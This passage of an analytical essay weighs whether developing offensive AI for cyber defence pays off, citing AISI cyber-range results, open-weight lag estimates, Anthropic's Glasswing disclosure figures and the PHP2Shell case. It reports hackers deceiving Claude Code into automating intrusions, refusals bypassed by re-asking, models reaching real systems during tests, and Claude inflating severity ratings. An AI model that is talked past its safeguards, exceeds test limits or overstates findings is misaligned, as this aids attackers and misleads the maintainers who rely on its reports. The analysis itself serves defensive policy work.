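In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Franklin Roosevelt that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of a rare form of uranium. They knew of no shelter that could protect people on a large scale, so they thought the best answer to a German bomb was to threaten to retaliate with a similar one.

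The US Army took over the American work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project. That year the German authorities concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept only a modest program of reactor research. American leaders had no firm evidence of this until late 1944, when Alsos, a scientific intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe, captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved a chain reaction in December 1942, but German physicists still had not done so when the war in Europe ended.

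The United States kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany gave up its own program. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had stopped, and was the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. He later recalled that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity and others because they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. The United States tested its first bomb on July 16, 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

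The decision to start the Manhattan Project was reasonable, even though the fear behind it turned out to be wrong. Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium, and even a small chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bomb justified spending a great deal. By December 1944 this reason no longer applied, but the project had other purposes by then, including ending the war with Japan, and had already spent most of its roughly $2 billion. The new purposes may have been good, but they called for a fresh decision, and there is little sign that the news about Germany prompted one. Anyone who funds an offensive AI program because of a rival could avoid continuing it without such a decision by stating at the start what evidence about the rival would end the program.

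### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets would have up to ten such missiles operational at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958, the agencies thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the real number seems to have been four.

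The analysts had mostly estimated what Soviet factories could produce if ordered to, because they had little evidence of what the factories were producing. They treated evidence that the Soviet Union could build the missiles as evidence that it would. Soviet leaders had found their first missile too cumbersome to deploy widely and were waiting for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hid this by boasting of mass production. The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the new American missiles, gave some of the highest estimates.

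President Dwight Eisenhower had seen photographs from U-2 spy flights and doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but he could not say why in public without revealing the flights. Kennedy's officials learned during their first year in office that the United States was ahead. They expanded the missile force anyway, to include 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

When intelligence is this poor, better information can be more useful than additional weapons, and it makes sense to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. Governments assessing AI have one advantage over the analysts of 1957, because they can download and test a rival country's open-weight models, though not the models it keeps secret.

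Fears about rivals were exaggerated in these two cases, but governments can also underestimate rivals. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

### Attackers already use AI

There is good evidence that adversaries want AI for cyberattacks, because some already use it. Anthropic described an early case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld (2025), the hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate 80–90% of the work of breaking in. They targeted about 30 technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports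 China-linked cyber campaign* that they succeeded against only a small number.

The hackers got this capability by manipulating an American company's commercial product, not by building their own. The case is therefore strong evidence that a state-backed group wanted AI for hacking, but it doesn't show that the group would have had the capability as soon without American work. The group might have found another model, perhaps a worse one.

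Official warnings became more urgent during 2026. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would transform cyber operations within months, not years. On November 3 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. But *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities being found. Developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

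Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements can be true. Attackers may have switched to AI without attacking much more often overall, and victims may have been slow to report what happened in September and October. But the earlier statement is no longer a good reason to think attackers are holding back.

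The NCSC also reports that attackers use agentic frameworks, which are programs that let a model plan an attack and operate hacking tools, with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent framework is Artex, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The attacks are fast, thorough and cheap, but they are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. None of the weaknesses they exploit is new, so the rise in attacks is not evidence that attackers can find zero-days as Mythos Preview does.

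*Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported in August that the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, was investigating an attacker who had exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses at one customer in under ten hours. The team's head estimated that this would have taken at least ten days without AI. The company has a commercial reason to emphasize such attacks because it sells protection against them, but the case fits what the NCSC later described.

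Two governments have since said that attackers used AI against them. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most benefits, was "AI-enabled". His office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI, according to Martin (2026) in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. Canada made a similarly cautious statement the same day about intrusions into its networks. Neither government has published technical evidence (KBY Technologies, *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*). Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because skilled people using ordinary scripts can also move quickly.

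None of this shows that many people want AI to help them make pathogens. Criminals can easily profit from extorting a company, but it is much harder to see how they would profit from an epidemic.

### What the best models can do

Attackers' current tools are well behind the strongest models. AISI measures the difference with cyber ranges, which models must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026. In later tests that AISI reported, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

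AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It represents a well-defended company, and the designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, all released between July and November. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

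| Model | Completed runs in which the model solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

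AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results are closer to what an attacker could do with a stolen copy or an equally capable open-weight model than to what a member of the public could do. The range had no security team watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. AISI also gave the models more internal access at the start than it had intended. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC as saying that the results don't prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The agency still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks.

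Tests on real products show a similar improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on current commercial software and hardware, again without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In June 2026, Epoch AI examined the public evidence on whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. It concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at developing exploits, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear because companies had also started spending much more to find them. A model can be ahead of trend without being ahead of its rivals, and skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 equaled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI dates both models' jumps in ability to the same month.

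### How long a head start lasts

A head start is the time between when the first party gets a capability and when a hostile party does. For cyber capabilities, a rough estimate is how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Closed models are available only through their developers, who can monitor users and cut them off.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On long attacks in cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused a task, AISI asked again a few times,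 so refusals were hardly an obstacle.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If the same delay applies, open-weight models will match it between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. The NCSC also expects comparable capability in open models during 2027. However, AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, so the delay could be longer.

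The estimated head start is closer to a maximum against hostile parties in general, because a state may already have an equally good secret model and a criminal may already have bought access to a closed one. Defenders also can't use the whole head start. If open-weight models catch up after five months and an organization needs three months to find flaws, fix them and install the patches, it has to start within the first two months. When Project Glasswing's partners began using Mythos Preview, organizations outside the project had no access to it, so at first they depended on patches that others made.

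A shorter delay doesn't necessarily mean that the leader's advantage has shrunk, because the leaders are also improving faster. The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking* reports two AISI estimates of how quickly performance on cyber tasks was doubling. The first, from late 2025, was every eight months, and the second, from February 2026, was every 4.7 months. If the follower is *L* months behind and performance doubles every *d* months, the leader's performance is this many times the follower's:

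$$2^{L/d}$$

With a delay of six to ten months and the slower doubling, the leader is 1.7 to 2.4 times as capable. With a delay of four to seven months and the faster doubling, the leader is 1.8 to 2.8 times as capable. So defenders with the best models may have as large an advantage as before, but less time to use it.

### Why a capability spreads while leaders stay ahead

The pattern has an economic explanation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of training a model. The performance *p* that a developer can reach depends on its spending *i* on computing:

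$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here *f*<sub>h</sub> is the amount of computation that the money buys, and *f*<sub>a</sub> is the performance that current algorithms get from that computation. Both improve over time, which has two effects. Under the access effect, reaching a given performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance, so the developers who spend the most can build more capable models. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first in the biggest spenders' models and later in those of other developers.

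In an image recognition example from Pilz and colleagues, the cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. At that rate, a developer with half the leader's budget would reach the leader's present performance about six months later, and one with a tenth of the budget about 21 months later. If the cost of hacking ability falls at a similar rate, we would expect developers who spend roughly half to two-thirds as much as the leaders to trail them by four to seven months. If the makers of open-weight models spend much less than that, they must also be catching up in some other way, such as by using methods that the leaders have published.

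The performance effect is encouraging for defenders, because the leader's next model can find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues note that a leader's advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Breaking into an unpatched server has something like a ceiling, because once a cheap model can do it, the attacker gains little from a better one. They also warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defense that even a superior model would not protect its holder.

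### How a leader can shorten its own head start

The third claim, that the rival would get the capability just as soon without our work, is the hardest to support. Suppose a rival gets the capability *H* months after we do, but would have gotten it *B* months after that same date if we had never built it. Our program gives us a head start of *H* months and brings the danger forward by *B* − *H* months. Premise 1 assumes that *B* equals *H*. If *H* is 6 and *B* is 8, we get six months to prepare and face the danger two months sooner, which may be worthwhile. If *B* is 30, we get the same six months but face the danger two years sooner.

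The atomic bomb shows how *H* can fall below *B*. The American head start over the Soviet Union lasted 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, which removed the risk of spending a fortune on something impossible. A few days later the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how its scientists had made the materials for a bomb, in general terms. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, also passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952.

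AI developers can lose time in the same ways. A company that announces a model able to find thousands of zero-days shows its competitors what is possible. The announcement of Mythos Preview probably mattered little to OpenAI, which released GPT-5.5 the same month, but it may have mattered to developers further behind.

Publishing can help attackers more directly. Pilz and colleagues point out that releasing a model's parameters lets others skip the cost of training it, and that nobody can reverse the release. Attackers have also adopted published defensive tools, such as the frameworks used in the recent attacks. According to the NCSC, developers designed these frameworks for red teaming, in which an organization hires people to attack its own systems. Attackers could probably have written something similar, but the published tools saved them the work.

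A developer can also lose control of a model. If someone steals a copy, the head start ends immediately, no matter how much the model cost to train. Even without stealing it, attackers may be able to use the model through a reseller or deceive it, as the hackers did with Claude Code.

How far *B* exceeds *H* depends on who "we" are. For one company, the two are probably close, because hacking ability comes with general skill and several companies are improving their models' general skill at about the same pace. If Anthropic had never trained Mythos Preview, attackers could still have waited for open-weight models to match GPT-5.5.

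*B* could be much larger for all the leading developers together. According to Pilz and colleagues, the price of AI computing halves about every two years. If algorithms stopped improving and only computing got cheaper, the developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 80 months to catch up instead of 21. This is an extreme case, because rivals' own researchers would keep improving algorithms. But each leading company can be right that stopping alone would hardly delay attackers, even if the companies' combined work brings the attackers' capability forward by years.

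## Finding flaws in order to fix them

The argument for offensive AI is strongest when defenders use it to find and fix software flaws, because a fixed flaw is useless to anyone who finds it later. How much this protects people depends on how many of the flaws found are fixed on the systems people use, and how soon.

### From discovery to installation

Finding and fixing a flaw takes five steps. Someone discovers a suspected flaw, and then they or someone else confirms it by reproducing the problem and judging how serious it is. The finder reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and release a patch. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch.

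AI has sped up discovery the most. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025. By late May, according to Anthropic, Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview.

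Confirming a flaw is slower than finding one. A model can supply a crash or a working exploit as evidence, but Anthropic still pays six outside security firms to reproduce its models' findings in open-source software, and it says this human review is the bottleneck. By convention, finders then keep the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if the maintainers finish early. This gives users time to update before attackers learn how the flaw works.

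AI can also write patches. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025. The organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven finalists entered systems that had to find and repair them without human help. Together, the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average. These are good results for a contest, where a patch only has to pass the organizers' tests. In practice, a maintainer also has to decide whether to accept the patch and then support it for years.

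How quickly a flaw gets patched depends heavily on who owns the code. In the first three weeks of an Anthropic service that scans companies' own software, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. At that point, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Some of those volunteers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

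### What it takes for testing to protect

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) work out when repeated testing and repair are enough. They model attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, but the mathematics works for any fixed list of flaws if three conditions hold. Each round of testing must have some minimum chance *ε* of finding each open flaw, the defender must repair every reported flaw before the next round, and later updates must not undo earlier repairs.

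Under these conditions, a flaw survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − *ε*, and survives *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If there are *N* flaws, the chance that at least one survives can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances:

$$P(\text{some flaw remains after } t \text{ rounds}) \le N(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

Because 1 − *ε* is never more than *e*<sup>−*ε*</sup>, this chance is at most *δ* once

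$$t \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, each with a 1% chance of discovery per round, and the defender wants to be 95% sure of having fixed them all. Then *N*/*δ* is 20,000, its natural logarithm is about 9.90, and the defender needs 991 rounds. The defender fixes most of the flaws much sooner. On average, no more than 366 remain after 100 rounds, and about 10 after 460. The defender spends the remaining rounds on the last few flaws, any one of which may be enough for an attacker.

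The number of flaws matters much less than the chance of finding each one. With 10,000 flaws instead of 1,000, the defender needs 1,221 rounds, only 23% more. With 1,000 flaws, raising the chance of discovery from 1% to 10% reduces the number of rounds to 100. This is a strong reason to want a better model. But the minimum chance has to hold for every flaw, including the most obscure. A model that finds thousands of ordinary mistakes but could never find one subtle flaw doesn't meet the first condition.

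A better finder also doesn't meet the other two conditions by itself. If only half of attempted repairs work, the chance of removing a given flaw in each round falls to 0.5%, and the defender needs 1,981 rounds. If one in a thousand repaired flaws reopens each round, the number of open flaws settles at about 91 instead of reaching zero. Similarly, if new code adds one flaw per round while the defender finds 1% of open flaws, the number settles at about 100.

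Majumdar and Chavan prove a weaker result for a system whose possible attacks keep growing in number. The defender eventually covers each particular attack, but at any moment there may be others it hasn't covered, and a persistent attacker can keep looking for them. Majumdar and Chavan also model how a defender should divide its budget between finding flaws in advance and recovering after a break-in. In their numerical experiments, faster recovery could shorten a break-in without making one less likely.

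### What Project Glasswing has fixed

Project Glasswing applies these steps to real software. By May 22, 2026, about six weeks after its launch, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Few partners have said how many of these bugs they have fixed.

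More is known about Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, because the company keeps a public ledger of them. An entry starts as a hash, a fingerprint computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match it. The totals for May are Anthropic's figures, which Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Later totals come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated in November.

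| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day over this period, while the number reported grew by about 21 a day. The true number of new reports was higher, because in November Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals.

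VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, gave a much harsher reading in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It compared the 37,966 findings with only 217 marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September. It also counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published that year, and knew of attackers exploiting only two.

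KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, accepts these numbers but disputes VulnCheck's reading of them. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed", but Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. Comparing fixes with the 37,966 candidates is also misleading. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as crashes and hypotheses before anyone has checked them, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The 12% in the table is therefore a fairer measure of how often reported flaws get fixed than VulnCheck's 0.6%.

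In Anthropic's ledger, a "duplicate" is an entry that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The 1,654 duplicates are therefore little evidence of what outsiders had found, though VulnCheck also treated them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first.

VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the reports is better founded. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they checked, but those were only about 17% of the total. The confirmed findings also include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains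 the data transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. He confirmed six as low severity and had not yet decided on the other nine.

Poor reports can slow down the repair of serious flaws, because the same few people have to read every report. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves the maintainers work, but attackers can now read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers can. Anthropic's models also tend to exaggerate how serious flaws are. KIberblick mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

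The ledger leaves out much that would make Glasswing look better. It has no record of what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, and Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing patches that open-source maintainers had released without an announcement. The ledger also leaves out the backlog of unreported bugs. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers after such a review. Some of the rest are duplicates or known issues, but Anthropic says many real bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. The ledger stops at the release of a patch, so it can't show how many computers are safer.

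In June, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that testing of Mythos had also found flaws in secret US government systems and software. This suggests that even closely guarded systems contain flaws that AI can find. It doesn't show that an outsider could have used the model to break into them, since such systems have other protections, or that the agencies have fixed the flaws.

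### PHP2Shell

A defensive find can also give attackers an opening. One example is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. They let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they remained unfixed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem.

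In 2026 the security company Calif used OpenAI's models to help work out an attack on a flaw in PHP. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) quotes a BBC correspondent, who explained that earlier researchers had been right to worry about the flaw but had lacked the skill to exploit it without AI. Calif told the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, and they spent months arranging for the largest web hosting companies to get the fix before its public release on October 21.

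Calif's exploit persuaded people that the flaws were worth fixing, which a description of the problem had failed to do for two years. This supports giving defenders models that can build exploits as well as find bugs. But the maintainers could have repaired the flaws in 2024 as a precaution, without anyone building an attack. One reason they didn't may be a shortage of people. Whittaker notes that the foundation gets more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same.

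The arrangement gave most large hosts time to prepare, but it didn't keep attackers out completely. One of the decoy servers Amazon runs to see what attackers try recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell on October 17, four days before the patch. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying it was unclear how the attacker had gotten the exploit. More attempts followed on October 21, starting about 12 hours before the patch's release. Tredger says details reportedly leaked, while Whittaker thinks the secret largely held and that a few skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

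Once the patch was out, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether they had installed it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Banks in Japan went offline. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks by October 22, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet succeeded. Tsai passes on one explanation, that the attack needs several requests to reach the same slot on a server, which is easy on a quiet test machine but hard on a busy website, where other visitors' requests keep changing the order.

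Some attacks did work. A researcher's decoy server recorded a successful one around October 24. The security company Dream later described what appeared to be a Chinese campaign that used AI and combined PHP2Shell with a second exploit. It had taken full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment linked to the US government. By December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The modest damage doesn't settle that question, because the emergency measures and the difficulty of the attack both reduced it, and nobody knows by how much.

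The repair was also incomplete. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP's maintainers issued no official fix for version 8.1 or older, so many servers need a larger upgrade to become safe. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that opened the same route. If something interrupts PHP while it is overwriting a visitor's session data, an attacker who controls the new data may be able to run code. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, closing one flaw had not covered related attacks, and the defenders had to find and repair this one separately.

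The discovery was probably still worthwhile. Attackers with similar models might well have worked out the same attack within months, with no patch ready and no advance notice to hosting companies. People running old versions of PHP are the most likely to be worse off, because they got no official patch and attackers learned from the publicity where to look.

### Defenders who patch late

A patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to see what the maintainers changed. AI makes this comparison faster. WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, released an emergency patch on July 17, 2026. The first attacks began about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), before most administrators had read the announcement.

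Some defenders fix flaws quickly. cPanel, which makes a program for managing web servers, says in *CVE-2026-41940* (2026) that it released a fix about 28 hours after confirming a serious flaw, and that over 98% of servers worldwide were later running an updated version. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't say how long the other servers stayed exposed before they updated. But the credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities usually take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

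In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's NCSC, argued that AI will not close this gap soon (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He said attackers can automate more freely because an exploit gives them a clear signal of success and a failed attempt usually does them little harm. A defender often can't tell whether a measure has worked, and has to act on live systems that people depend on. A patch that cuts off remote access for a company's staff may do as much harm as an attack, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Operators also have a recent reason to be cautious about agents, because models from four companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer.

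Chismon's argument applies mainly to the last step, installation. Earlier in the process, defenders do have clear signals. They can check whether an input still crashes a program after a repair, and they can do this on a copy where mistakes harm nobody. This is why the entrants in DARPA's contest could automate patching. It is much harder to test whether a change will break an old accounting program that a hospital relies on, because often nobody has written down what that program needs.

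The NCSC is trying to automate more of cyber defense anyway. Its planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly describes pairs of "red" agents that attack and "blue" agents that defend, possibly without human intervention. Chismon says such agents are not yet ready for organizations to rely on, and recommends starting with low-risk work such as summarizing threat reports. The NCSC also worked with AISI on a guide to defensive uses of AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists strengthening systems and improving threat detection among those uses.

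Organizations that already patch slowly have the most to lose. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them trailing-edge organizations. They run old software and employ too few security staff. Some have stayed that way through inertia, but others may have made a fairly sensible bet that no attacker would bother with them. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make that a bad bet, because cheaper attacks make small targets worth attacking. They also expect exploits to appear sooner after a flaw becomes known. A slow organization would then need to patch faster than today's best defenders do.

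The record rate of patching in 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued more patches than ever in the months after June. By May, one Palo Alto Networks release already contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft said that its own patch numbers would keep growing. So companies with paid staff have managed to find and fix many more flaws.

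This is weaker evidence that their customers are safer. A count of released patches doesn't include the work of installing them, and an administrator who was already behind may now have five times as many decisions to make.

### When a fix arrives in time

Maintainers have to release a fix before attackers can find the flaw, and users have to install it before attackers can turn the patch into an exploit.

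Count the days from the defender's discovery. Let *H* be the day on which attackers would find the flaw without help, *r* the day on which the maintainers release a patch, *w* the time attackers need to turn that patch into an exploit, and *i* the time a user takes to install it. Attackers can use the flaw from day *H* or day *r* + *w*, whichever comes first, and the user is safe from day *r* + *i*. If the result is positive, the user is therefore exposed for

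$$r + i - \min(H,\; r + w) \text{ days}$$

For flaws that only the newest models can find, AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind suggests an *H* of about 120 to 210 days. *H* is shorter if details leak or if an attacker already has a comparable model. Suppose *H* is 150 days, maintainers take two weeks to release a fix (the average Anthropic gives for serious bugs found by Mythos Preview), and attackers need 90 minutes after the release to exploit the flaw, as with WordPress. A user whose software updates itself within a day is exposed for a little under 23 hours. A user who takes three months to update is exposed for almost all of that time. If the maintainers don't release a fix until day 300, even the user who updates within a day is exposed for 151 days.

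The encouraging two-week average probably leaves out the bugs that maintainers had not yet fixed. At the rate of the past few months, they would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws that have no known patch, and would fix only about 700 of them in seven months. They can still protect people much better than this rate suggests by fixing the most dangerous flaws first, since many of the others may be minor or not real. They need reliable reports to do that, so a developer with a very good model may protect people more by paying to have flaws confirmed and fixed than by running the model on another thousand projects.

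The second deadline is harder to meet, because few organizations can install a patch by hand within 90 minutes. It helps to update automatically, to give large hosts the fix in advance, as the PHP Foundation did, or to take a system offline until it is safe. Releasing a patch can expose slow users to attack sooner. In the example, attackers learn of the flaw on day 14 instead of day 150. Slow users still benefit if attackers would otherwise have found the flaw first, because the attacks would have begun before a patch existed. But if nobody else would ever have found the flaw, users who never install the patch would have been better off without the discovery.

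Fixes therefore tend to arrive before attackers can find the flaws in browsers, cloud services and other software whose makers have paid staff and can update it directly. For such software, a model that finds flaws earlier than attackers can is worth having. Volunteer projects often don't write fixes in time, and trailing-edge organizations don't install them in time, because both lack the people to do this work.

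## Keeping flaws secret for later use

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it for repair or keep it secret to spy on or attack others. It can't do both for long, because a patch also protects its targets. CyberScoop points out that people and companies all over the world use the same programs, so a secret flaw is useful only while everyone who uses them is vulnerable, including the government's own citizens.

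Governments have real reasons to keep some flaws secret. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued in 2017 that such flaws may help against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). Early warning of an attack could be worth more than repairing the flaw. American officials call the ideal flaw to keep NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", because no adversary could find or exploit it.

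Suppose that a year's use of a flaw is worth *u*. During that year, a hostile party has a chance *p* of getting the flaw, by finding it or stealing it, and would then do extra damage *M* because no patch exists. Keeping the flaw for the year is worthwhile only if

$$u > pM$$

If *u* is $100 million and *M* is $1 billion, the government should keep the flaw secret only if *p* is below 10%. Outsiders can't check *u* because agencies don't publicize their successes, but researchers have tried to estimate part of *p*.

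### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

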